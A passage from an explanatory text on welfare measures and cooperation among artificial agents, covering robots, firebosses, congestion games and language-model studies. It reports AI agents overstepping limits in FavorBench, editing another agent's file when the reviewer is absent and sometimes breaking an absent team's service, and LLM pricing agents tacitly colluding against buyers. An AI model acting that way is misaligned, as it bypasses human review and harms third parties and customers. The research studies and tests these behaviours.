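| B | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | **4** | 64 |
| C | 6, 6, 2 | 14 | 2 | **72** |

Option A has the highest sum of utilities, B the highest minimum and C the highest product. All three are Pareto optimal, so that standard can't decide between them. In Endriss and colleagues' examples, the satellite's owners might choose B and the internet traders A. Endriss and colleagues also describe an "elitist" measure, the utility of the best-off agent, for groups that exist so that at least one member can reach its goal, such as three robots searching a building for the same lost key.

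*Welfare engineering* means choosing a welfare measure to suit an application and then designing the agents' behaviour to match. The choice of measure affects what the agents need to know. If two agents exchange tasks and their combined utility rises, the sum for the whole group rises too, provided the exchange affects nobody else. The two agents can check this between themselves, but they would need to know everyone's utility to find out whether a deal helps the worst-off member.

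Designers of language-model assistants also have to choose a measure. *GTAlign* (2025) trains assistants to raise the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product itself. The paper's reason is that this score falls to zero if either side's welfare does, however high the other's is.

### Cooperative agents with different standards

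In an open system, different companies may choose different measures. Suppose two robots can work together on plan X or plan Y, with these payoffs, which come from a game in Stastny and colleagues' paper:

| | Column robot follows X | Column robot follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| Row robot follows X | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row robot follows Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

One company's robot is built to maximise the sum of the payoffs, so it follows X, which has a sum of 5 compared with 4 for Y. The other company's robot is built to maximise the lowest payoff, so it follows Y, where the lowest payoff is 2 compared with 1 for X. Because they follow different plans, both get 0, although neither robot is selfish and either plan would have been better for both. The product of the payoffs is higher if the robots choose between the plans by tossing a coin that both can see. The expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with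 a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either plan alone.

Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. Team reasoning does not remove it, because the robots must agree on what is best for them as a group before they can work out what the group should do. Welfare functions still rule out some demands. If one outcome gives the robots 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no welfare function that treats both robots alike ranks the second higher.

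The problem is hard to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma because that game has only one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents and then matched agents from different pairs. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and a similar game about collecting coins, the newly matched agents typically cooperated. In games with several competing ways to cooperate, newly matched agents did slightly worse than the original pairs if they shared a welfare function, and much worse if they didn't. In one of these games, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's attempt at a fairer division for a betrayal and punished it.

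More flexible agents did better. Each had a set of acceptable welfare functions and switched at random to another when it noticed its partner following a different one. They failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. These sets work much like the lists of acceptable outcomes that Rosenschein and Genesereth's agents announced. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's welfare function. A company can therefore gain by building a stubborn agent, as long as the other company does not.

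### Which standard do language models use?

Tests of language models give conflicting results. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having each distribute work among twelve smaller models. In each of 63 simulations, the tested model assigned 50 questions one at a time. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to the cost of producing them. Each question counted as a benefit to the model that received it, so fairness depended on how equally the tested model shared out the questions. The overall score was efficiency multiplied by fairness.

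Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models were strongly utilitarian, favouring productivity even when it led to severe inequality. But the most efficient model scored only about 69 for efficiency, whereas a simple rule of giving work to the most efficient recipients scored 122. The models' allocations were therefore unequal without being as efficient as they could have been. No model matched the overall score of that rule, or of another that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks, and 15 of the 20 scored below random assignment. One possible reason is that the models could see only the three most recent rounds. Limiting the length of their answers made them favour efficiency more, while threats or temptations in the prompt could make them share more equally.

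In medicine, models seem to lean the other way. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics, and all of them put justice first. They mostly took justice to mean equal shares, and less often chose options based on need. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on the same problems of dividing indivisible goods. The models preferred stricter standards of fairness than people did, but also behaved more selfishly. Their judgements depended on how the researchers presented the information, and fine-tuning on current datasets did little to bring those judgements closer to people's.

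These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that any one model changes its standard between work and medicine. But they give designers little reason to assume that a model told to "do what is best for everyone" will apply the sum, the minimum or any other fixed measure of welfare.

### Favours at the expense of absent teams

Every welfare function must also specify whose welfare counts. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies what happens when agents leave out someone their actions affect. Suppose Alice, a coding agent, needs a change to a file that belongs to Bob, another agent. She cannot edit it herself and is supposed to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that harm nobody. When the reviewer is unavailable, Bob can still do her a *favour* by editing the file for her. He stays within his permissions, but nobody has checked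 whether the change will break a service that belongs to Dave, who is not there.

Choudhury and colleagues built the FavorBench benchmark around this situation. Two copies of the same model worked through twelve tasks, with a reviewer only for the first two. Only the requester depended on the other agent, so the owner could not expect a favour in return. The two agents shared no reward and were never instructed to help each other. Some tasks were traps in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service, but a safe change was also possible. By default, the agents did not learn about any harm to that team.

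Across four models and 400 runs, the owner did a favour in 47% of the tasks without a reviewer, and 59% of runs included at least one favour. Explicit refusals were rare, at 1.4%. In about half of the favours, the owner responded to a request sent only to the reviewer. Of the favours on trap tasks, 44% harmed the absent team, but this share varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe change, with harm rates of 0% and 1.4% in two versions of the test, while Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 75% in one version. In a second test, on code from real open-source projects, 95% of runs included a favour.

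Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies with one of the models, GPT-6-Luna. They tested the last two remedies on trap tasks only, so these have their own baseline:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours on trap tasks that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 86% | 44.7% |
| Rule: send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% |
| Rule: edit only what your own task requires | 0% | – |
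| No shared message channel | 20% | 33.3% |
| No remedy, trap tasks only | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harmful favours | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Report on which change broke something | 87% | 20.7% |

The first rule failed because it restricted the requester instead of the owner. Requesters stopped asking owners directly, but owners still read the messages to the reviewer and stepped in. The second rule restricted the owner and ended favours completely, but it also left requesters unable to finish their tasks, even when the change they needed would have harmed nobody.

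The report on broken code instead showed the owner that Dave existed and what the last change had done to him, without making the owner less helpful. In the weighted decision rule, this added Dave, who had been missing from the sum. A larger social weight would not have had this effect, and if the owner counts only itself and Alice, it makes the harmful change more likely.

Helpfulness also depended on spare capacity. Owners normally had 15 turns per task. With 8 turns, favours fell from 86% to 43% of tasks, and with 4 they disappeared. When owners with 4 turns were told to help if they could, favours returned to 87%, so 4 turns had been enough to help. Mohamed and Huhns's benevolent cars likewise helped only when they had time to spare.

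### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

When agents set prices, the people outside the group are the customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers, each run by a language model. The models were the cheapest from four providers, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The sellers could not communicate, and their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each seller would earn 0.08 per period if all four charged the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05.

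The sellers face a social dilemma. If three charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 and the others drop to 0.08 each. By the standards used for the two robots in the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping the price high is cooperation. It raises the four sellers' combined profit from 0.33 to 0.80, a gain of about 0.48. But Lee's demand formula implies that buyers lose about 0.66, on the standard measure of what they gain from a purchase. Total welfare is therefore greater at the high price if only the sellers are counted, but greater at the low price if the buyers are included.

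When all four sellers in a market used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none, but buyers did not benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. A measure of collusion based only on profit would miss this harm.

Earlier in 2026, Keppo, Li and colleagues had found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion broke down more easily. Two sellers instructed to take a long-term view charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one of them was short-sighted, and to 7% when one had less data about past prices. With more long-term sellers, it was 36% for three, 11% for four and only 3% for five. Lee found, however, that mixing models from different providers did not by itself reduce collusion,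 and that mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Differences in sellers' aims or information may protect buyers, but using models from different providers is not enough.

Fear of retaliation seems to be part of the cause. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues, who inserted worries about price wars into agents' reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices rose significantly. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut in ways that resembled punishment. When sellers expect one another to keep prices high and punish those who don't, the high price has the form of a norm. An agent that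 learned how to behave from what other sellers punished would learn to keep its price high.

### What norms settle and what they hide

Some norms, such as keeping right, don't require comparing one robot's welfare with another's, because no robot would do better under the opposite rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz's useful laws come close to avoiding such comparisons.

Most norms help some agents more than others. The law for the two trains at the tunnel always lets the westbound train go first. Its designer never had to quantify either train's delay, but the eastbound passengers wait just as they would if someone had decided their time mattered less. Similarly, the rule that coding agents may edit only what their own task requires puts the absent teams' safety ahead of the requesters' work. That priority may be sensible, since the owner does not know whom a change might harm, but it is still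 a judgement about whose losses matter more.

Choudhury and colleagues describe, but did not test, a less strict rule that would allow a favour if a reliable check showed that no third party would lose by it. The check would only need to establish whether each party loses, not how much, so the parties' utilities would not need a common unit. But it would need a complete list of the people affected, and the rule would block a change that saved Alice a day of work but delayed Dave by a second. Allowing that change would require comparing Alice's gain with Dave's loss.

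Mechanisms that use payments, such as VCG, implicitly compare people's welfare by treating a unit of money as equally important to everyone. In the VCG vote on the charging point, robot A's reported value of 10 for the north end outweighed the total of 9 that B and C reported for the south. But these values were in money, and if A's owner is much richer than the owners of B and C, 10 may matter less to A's owner than 9 does to them.

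People still have to make these judgements, but a norm lets them do so once, openly, and with more information than an agent has when it acts. Laws against price-fixing protect buyers without requiring a pricing agent to estimate what each buyer loses. A written instruction is not enough, though. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared outside enforcement with an instruction not to collude, in markets where agents chose quantities rather than prices. According to Lee's summary, only enforcement reduced collusion.

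That advantage disappears when agents develop or learn a norm among themselves, and such norms can be harmful and hard to remove. The buyers in Lee's markets had no part in setting the high price and could punish a seller only by not buying.

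## Does concern for others help the group, and can it survive selfish agents?

Robots that take one another's interests into account may still serve the group badly, because each decides alone and their choices can combine to produce results none of them aimed for. Even when their concern for others helps the group, selfish robots may gain more from it than the robots that provide it. Owners who compared results would then have a reason to switch to selfish robots.

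These questions are hard to settle by observing people, because someone who lends a neighbour a ladder may be kind or may expect a favour in return. An experimenter who builds the agents can set their concern for others to a chosen value and observe the effect.

### Fighting fires with borrowed bulldozers

Hogg and Jennings ran this experiment with six firebosses at each of the five settings from selfish to selfless. Each fireboss had one, two or three bulldozers, and a fire needed at most three. Each run had two to six fires under randomly generated conditions, and the results are averages over 12 runs. Selfish firebosses asked for bulldozers but never lent any, while selfless ones lent whenever they could and did not ask.

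When all six firebosses had the same attitude, balanced groups lost the least land across the park. Their firebosses borrowed and lent bulldozers only when the borrower clearly stood to gain more than the lender risked. Groups with a social tendency also generally did well. Selfless groups did worse than either, because bulldozers that could have helped stood idle in neighbouring regions. Groups with the two more selfish attitudes did worst, because their firebosses wasted time asking neighbours who were unlikely to lend. When each fireboss had three bulldozers, attitudes mattered much less because they had little need to borrow.

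Hogg and Jennings were surprised that firebosses with a social tendency did very badly, measured individually, when bulldozers were scarce. They suggest that an extra bulldozer was so valuable that these firebosses asked for one despite their concern for others. Their neighbours could not spare one, and the fire spread while the firebosses waited for an answer.

This explanation doesn't fit the decision rule well. A fireboss with a social tendency gives each neighbour's losses three times the weight of its own, so it should ask less often and lend more readily than a balanced one. The individual results also came from one sample fireboss, which may not have been typical. If all six decide alike, the park's loss is the sum of their individual losses, so they cannot all do very badly while the park does well.

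Hogg and Jennings then made 25%, 50% or 75% of the group selfish. Selfless firebosses lost more and more land as the selfish share grew. Balanced firebosses suffered less because they kept bulldozers they needed more than the borrower did. Hogg and Jennings mention a similar pattern in earlier simulations by Cesta and colleagues, in which exploiters lowered the group's performance, especially when resources were scarce.

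Adding a few selfish firebosses improved a selfless group's performance. Selfless firebosses rarely ask for help, so a selfish one that does ask puts an idle bulldozer to work. As the share of selfish firebosses grew, too few lenders remained and the benefit disappeared. Balanced firebosses ask for help when they need it, even without selfish agents in the group.

### Adjusting concern and learning whom to ask

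In another experiment, Hogg and Jennings gave firebosses the second level of control, which adjusts the social weight and the choice of neighbours to consider. In some conditions this cut an individual fireboss's losses by almost half compared with fixed attitudes, and the park as a whole also lost less land. However, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of changing the weight from the benefit of asking more promising neighbours or deciding faster.

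Hogg and Jennings also let firebosses learn from the replies they received. Each fireboss kept an estimate of how much land it would save by asking each neighbour for help. Suppose the estimate for one neighbour is 8 hectares and the fireboss moves it halfway towards each new result. A refusal saves no land, so the estimate falls to 4 after one refusal and to 2 after a second. The fireboss then usually asks someone else.

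Learning reduced losses further, and firebosses that revised their estimates faster did better, especially when each had only one bulldozer. Trying out more neighbours mostly made things worse, partly because some were so far away that the fire spread before their bulldozers arrived.

The benefit of learning depended on the other firebosses. Groups in which all six learned did best. A single learner among selfish firebosses did much worse and gained little from learning faster, because it could learn only that nobody would lend. An agent can learn to avoid wasting time on selfish partners, but it still needs some partners willing to help.

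These experiments are good evidence that concern for others can help a group, but weak evidence about how much concern is best. They cover six agents in one simulated park, and Hogg and Jennings do not explain how they made 25% or 75% of six firebosses selfish. All the firebosses also measured success in hectares, and none misreported how badly it needed a bulldozer.

Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, tested a related principle on agents that unload lorries at a warehouse. They report that it let both the individual agents and the whole system perform well. This gives the idea some support outside the park, again in a setting where agents share a job.

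### How much concern a game requires

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, propose a measure of how much concern agents need in a given game. They add to each agent's payoff a share of the whole group's total:

new payoff = own payoff + α × total payoff

The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium. In the two robots' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each robot 2 and the pair 4. A robot that defects alone gets 3, and the pair's total falls to 3. Cooperation is therefore stable if 2 + 4α ≥ 3 + 3α, so the selfishness level is 1.

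This matches the threshold for the weighted decision rule. With α = 1, a robot counts its own payoff twice (once directly and once as part of the total) and its partner's payoff once, so its weight on itself is 2/3.

The same calculation works for any game with a finite number of outcomes and a single best one. For each agent that could gain by abandoning the best outcome, Apt and Schäfer divide the agent's gain by the group's loss and call the result the *appeal factor*. The largest appeal factor is the game's selfishness level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector gains 1 and the pair loses 1, so the appeal factor is 1.

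The level depends on how the benefits of helping spread. Suppose each of *n* robots can send a report that costs it *c* and brings every other robot *b*. The selfishness level is then

*c* / (*b*(*n* − 1) − *c*)

With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the concern for others that an agent needs is 1 for two robots but only 1/19 for eleven, because each report then helps ten others instead of one.

When agents share a fixed return, larger groups need more concern. In a public goods game, members pay into a pool, a central authority multiplies the total by *m*, and everyone gets an equal share of the result. If *m* is larger than 1 but no larger than *n*, the selfishness level is

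(1 − *m*/*n*) / (*m* − 1)

With *m* = 2, the minimum concern for others at which a member will contribute is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.98 in a group of a hundred. The minimum is higher in the larger group because a member that contributes 1 gets back only 0.02.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including the *tragedy of the commons*, in which agents overuse a shared resource. To see how this can happen, suppose that, starting from the best possible outcome, an agent that takes an extra amount *x* from the resource gains *x* and lowers the group's total by *x*². If it takes 0.1, its gain is ten times the group's loss, and if it takes 0.01, a hundred times the loss. So the agent will always take a little extra, however large α is.

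But an infinite level does not necessarily mean a bad result. With α = 10, the agent does best by taking an extra 0.05, which lowers the total by only 0.0025. The measure depends on whether the outcome is exactly optimal, not on how close it is.

A low selfishness level can also be misleading, because it requires only that *some* equilibrium be the best outcome. The Hi-Lo game has a level of 0 because meeting at the north door is already an equilibrium, but two selfish robots can still get stuck meeting at the south door.

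### When concern makes congestion worse

Agents that care about one another can also get stuck in poor outcomes that selfish agents would avoid. Researchers have studied this in *congestion games*, where agents choose routes or other resources that become slower as more agents use them. The *price of anarchy* is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay, so a value of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves the lowest possible delay.

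Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, consider agents that give a weight of 1 − α to their own cost and α to the group's total cost. If delays grow in proportion to traffic, the price of anarchy is at most

(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

The worst-case figure rises from 2.5 for selfish agents (α = 0) to 3 for agents that care only about the total (α = 1), which means the worst case gets worse as concern grows. Agents with α = 1 count everyone's cost equally, like Hogg and Jennings's balanced agents.

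An invented example with two robots shows why. Each has a corridor of its own, which takes 2 minutes with one robot in it and 4 minutes with two. Each robot can drive straight down its own corridor or take a detour through the other robot's corridor and then up a ramp, which takes another 3 minutes. The times in minutes, with robot A's first, are:

| | B drives straight | B takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
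| A drives straight | 2, 2 | 4, 7 |
| A takes the detour | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Selfish robots always drive straight because that is faster whatever the other does, and their total is 4 minutes. If two balanced robots are both taking the detour, their total is 10 minutes. If A alone drove straight, it would save 1 minute but delay B by 2, raising the total to 11. A therefore keeps taking the detour, and so does B, although each would save 3 minutes if they switched together.

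A robot stays on the detour here if its weight on itself is below 2/3, and below the same threshold it always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the ramps take 4 minutes, balanced robots can get stuck at a total of 12 minutes, three times the minimum, which matches Chen and colleagues' worst case.

Balanced robots can also both drive straight, and neither would then have a reason to change. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) finds that concern for others improves the best equilibrium but worsens the worst one. Balanced agents always have an equilibrium with the minimum total cost, while for selfish agents even the best equilibrium can have a total cost up to about 1.58 times the minimum.

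When agents care only about others, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if two selfless robots share a corridor, either would switch to an empty route, however long, to save the other a minute.

The problem in the example arises because the robots decide one at a time. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee improves when small groups of altruistic agents can choose their routes together. It also reports that when agents decide separately, even the best possible objective for each agent lowers the worst case only to about 2.01. In the example, two robots that compared all four combinations would both drive straight. Team reasoners would do the same without having to talk.

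Concern for others helps the group more reliably when choices are simpler. Chen and colleagues discuss cases where every agent picks one resource from the same list, such as jobs that each need one of several machines. If all agents have the same level of concern, α, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + α). This bound falls from 4/3 for selfish agents to 1 for agents that care only about the total. In a mix of these two types, the bound also falls as the share of altruists grows.

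### Altruistic vans and selfish cars

Road traffic has so many vehicles that no single one makes a noticeable difference. If all drivers consider the delay they cause others, traffic as a whole is as fast as possible. But Brown (2020) proves in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* that a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can be slower than selfish drivers alone.

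Brown's example has only three routes. I have invented the names and times in this version. Half the traffic is vans, which can take a ring road or a bridge, and the other half is cars, which can take either of those or a tunnel. The ring road always takes 20 minutes and the tunnel always takes 10. The bridge's delay is proportional to its traffic, and is 10 minutes when half of all traffic uses it.

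If everyone is selfish, the vans can take the bridge and the cars the tunnel, so every trip takes 10 minutes. If the vans are altruistic, they also count the delay they cause others. A van on the bridge spends 10 minutes there and adds a combined 10 minutes to other vehicles' trips, so the bridge seems no better to it than 20 minutes on the ring road. All the vans may therefore take the ring road, leaving the bridge to the cars. The cars gain nothing, because they still take 10 minutes, as they would in the tunnel. The vans now take 20, so the average trip rises to 15 minutes.

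The average trip time increases by at most half when delays grow in proportion to traffic and the network is built by joining roads end to end or side by side. This worst case occurs when exactly half the drivers are altruistic. With 10% or 90% altruists, the increase is at most 10%. The increase can be larger when delays grow faster with traffic. If a road's delay can grow with the fourth power of its traffic, the average trip can take three times as long when half the drivers are altruistic.

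The vans do harm because they cannot use the tunnel. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that on networks of this kind a larger share of altruists never makes total congestion worse if all drivers can use every route. With access to the tunnel, the vans in the example would take it. A city that lets only some vehicles use a shortcut therefore cannot assume that altruistic driving software will reduce congestion.

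These are worst cases, and they don't contradict the results from the park. Firebosses that wanted a bulldozer could ask for it, but the robots and vans could not arrange to change their routes together.

### Agents that learn to cooperate

In 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research programme on such problems in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They argued that AI research had paid too little attention to situations where agents' interests partly conflict, and they listed four things that help agents cooperate:

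- understanding what others want and are likely to do
- communicating
- making commitments that others can believe
- institutions, such as norms and rules

The programme covers cooperation among machines, among people, and between the two. Dafoe and colleagues warned that better cooperation within a group can harm outsiders, as when sellers collude, and that skills useful for cooperation can also help an agent coerce others.

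Much of this work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually repeats those that bring more reward. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, changed the reward so that agents dislike unequal results. They adapted a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two agents, it is:

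*U* = own reward − *e* × (amount by which the other is ahead) − *g* × (amount by which the agent itself is ahead)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The weight *e* acts like envy and *g* like guilt. In larger groups, the agent averages these differences over all the others. Rewards arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which recent rewards count most.

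The robots' Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this differs from a fixed social weight. Against a partner that cooperates, a robot scores 2 by cooperating and 3 − 3*g* by defecting, so it cooperates if *g* is above 1/3. Against a partner that defects, it scores 1 by defecting and −3*e* by cooperating, so it defects. A robot with enough guilt therefore cooperates with cooperators and protects itself from defectors by defecting, whereas one with a large enough fixed social weight cooperates with both.

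To do so, it has to predict what its partner will do. With *g* = 0.6 and *e* = 1, cooperating is worthwhile only if the robot thinks its partner is at least 83% likely to cooperate. Two such robots that distrust each other will both defect, although both would rather cooperate.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, guilt led agents to clean more and raised the group's total reward. In Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent was enough for an improvement because it punished agents that picked too many apples. This changed the incentives of the other four, so they did not have to care about inequality themselves.

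Kevin McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a *social value orientation*, a term from psychology for how a person prefers to divide rewards with others. They expressed it as an angle. Plot an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis, and draw a line from the origin to that point. The line's angle is 0° if only the agent gets something, 45° if both amounts are equal, and 90° if only the others get something. The agent then maximises

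*U* = own reward − *k* × |preferred angle − actual angle|

where *k* is how much it cares about its preferred division.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that prefers 45° behaves much like one with guilt and envy. If its partner cooperates, cooperating gives an angle of 45° and a score of 2, while defecting gives 0° and a score of 3 − 45*k*. It therefore cooperates if *k* is above 1/45. If its partner defects, it defects too, because mutual defection also gives 45°. An agent that prefers 90° cooperates whether its partner cooperates or defects if *k* is above 1/45, so a selfish partner can exploit it.

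McKee and colleagues compared populations whose agents all had the same orientation with populations of mixed orientations. Agents trained in mixed populations learned policies that worked particularly well with a range of partners. An agent trained only with generous partners may never have learned how to respond to a selfish one.

In later simulations, from 2023, agents could depart from their usual orientation depending on how well recent tasks had gone. Groups of these agents had about the same total welfare as groups with fixed orientations, but much less inequality between the more selfish and the less selfish agents.

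### Surviving selfish partners

The two robots' payoffs show how concern for others can help a group and still die out. Suppose a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. A share *s* always defects, and the rest always cooperate because they have a large fixed social weight. A cooperator earns 2(1 − *s*) on average and a defector earns 3 − 2*s*. The population's average is 2 − *s*, so each additional cooperator raises it. But a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator, whatever the value of *s*. If owners copy whichever program earns more, the cooperators disappear and the average falls to 1. SPIRE's free riders had a similar but smaller advantage.

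Agents can avoid this if their concern is *conditional*, so that they cooperate only with partners that would do the same. If they recognise such partners perfectly, they earn 2 with each other and 1 with defectors. Defectors earn 1 with everyone, so conditional cooperators do better whenever there are at least two of them.

Recognition is rarely perfect. Suppose a conditional agent identifies its partner's type correctly with probability *q*, whichever type it is. It then earns *q* + 1 − *s* on average, while a defector earns 3 − 2*q* − 2*s* + 2*qs*. The conditional agent comes out ahead only if *q* is above (2 − *s*)/(3 − 2*s*):

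| Share of defectors | Accuracy needed for conditional agents to earn more |
|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 67% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% |

Conditional cooperators must judge their partners more accurately when more agents defect, so conditional cooperation is easier to maintain than to introduce. When nine agents in ten defect, even a new conditional cooperator that judges its partners correctly 90% of the time earns less than a defector.

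Agents can learn whether a partner is selfish from its record, as Hogg and Jennings's learners did by counting refusals. Selfish firebosses were easy to identify because they never lent bulldozers when asked. Selfish negotiators are harder to detect. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, point out that an agent can seem open about its preferences while misstating them to get a better deal. A negotiator that tries to raise everyone's welfare may then make concessions to an agent that only pretends to need them.

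Stern and colleagues built a negotiating agent, HerbT+, whose user chooses how much weight it gives to social welfare. It judges how much an offer is worth to each of the other agents by estimating how likely that agent is to accept it, rather than by relying on what the agent says it wants. For example, if three people are choosing a date for a course and one would probably accept Monday but probably reject Friday, HerbT+ infers that Monday is worth more to that person. A selfish agent can still refuse good offers to appear more demanding, but it then risks reaching no agreement, and its utility falls with every round of delay.

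Stern and colleagues compared HerbT+ with 15 leading agents from a yearly negotiation competition, in negotiations that involved 63 of the competition's agents. With few exceptions, HerbT+ scored highest on its own goal when that goal gave substantial weight to social welfare. This is evidence that an agent can pursue the general good without trusting its partners' statements. It doesn't show that such agents would drive out selfish ones, because the comparison scored each agent on a mixture of its own utility and social welfare, and a selfish owner would care only about the agent's own utility.

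Newcomers to an open system have no record to judge, and a selfish agent can behave well until it has a good reputation, then defect when the stakes are high. It can also return under a new name. Two conditional agents that both wait for proof before cooperating will never start, but any newcomer can exploit an agent that always cooperates first. With the robots' payoffs, sending a first report to a defector lowers the sender's payoff by 1. If the partner is a conditional cooperator, each later round of cooperation raises each robot's payoff by 1 compared with mutual defection. Over ten further rounds, the first report is therefore worth the risk if the chance of meeting such a partner is above about 10%. A robot that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to send the report if the two will never meet again.

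## How language-model agents act when private and common interests conflict

Hogg and Jennings gave every fireboss a social weight, and Hughes and colleagues added terms for guilt and envy to their agents' rewards. Designers set no such values for an agent built on a large language model. How it treats others depends on the human text it learned from, the later training that made it helpful, and the instructions of whoever deploys it. If these already lead it to take the group into account, designers may not need to add weights, incentives or rules.

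Studies disagree about how cooperative language models are. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls them "surprisingly cooperative" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and describes a test in which three models cooperated at least as much as a typical person. *CoopEval* includes a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the two robots' game. In that game and three other social dilemmas, newer models almost always defected when they played only once. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Defection may have been common partly because CoopEval's instructions told each model to maximise its own points.

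### Reasoning models in a public goods game

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models no goal. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. If all seven agents use the same pool, an agent that contributes 1 token loses 0.77 tokens overall, and the other six gain 1.37 in total. A selfish agent therefore contributes nothing, while a balanced one, which counts every agent equally, contributes all 20.

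Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. In one of them, members could spend a second allowance of 20 tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. A reward moved 1 token from the giver to the recipient. A punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. The results were:

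| Model | Average contribution | Share contributing 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
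| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All five contributed less than the four conventional models. People who played the original version of this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can push models towards strategies that are individually rational but bad for the group. The models' written explanations are consistent with this. For example, o1-mini's stated reason for contributing nothing was that this maximised its own payoff.

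o3-mini fits this pattern less well, because it contributed more when it reasoned more, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. CoopEval also found that two recent models without reasoning defected as consistently as the reasoning models. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, report a similar contrast between GPT-4o, which cooperates too much and responds little to incentives, and o3-mini, which comes closer to maximising its payoff. The change may therefore have more to do with how developers train newer models than with whether the models reason before they choose. CoopEval suggests that developers now train even models without reasoning on reasoning written by other models.

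Contributing more did not always make a group better off. With contributions of 12.6 tokens, o3-mini at high effort should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round, but it earned only 37.0, less than if no agent had contributed or punished. This is probably because each punishment destroys 4 tokens, and the model punished almost as often as it rewarded. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more, rarely punished, and earned 48.1. People had punished more often than they rewarded.

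### Giving when it helps nobody

A model that contributes may be responding to the group's needs, or it may contribute out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, distinguished these explanations with a game in which contributing is sometimes pointless. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a probability they know in advance.

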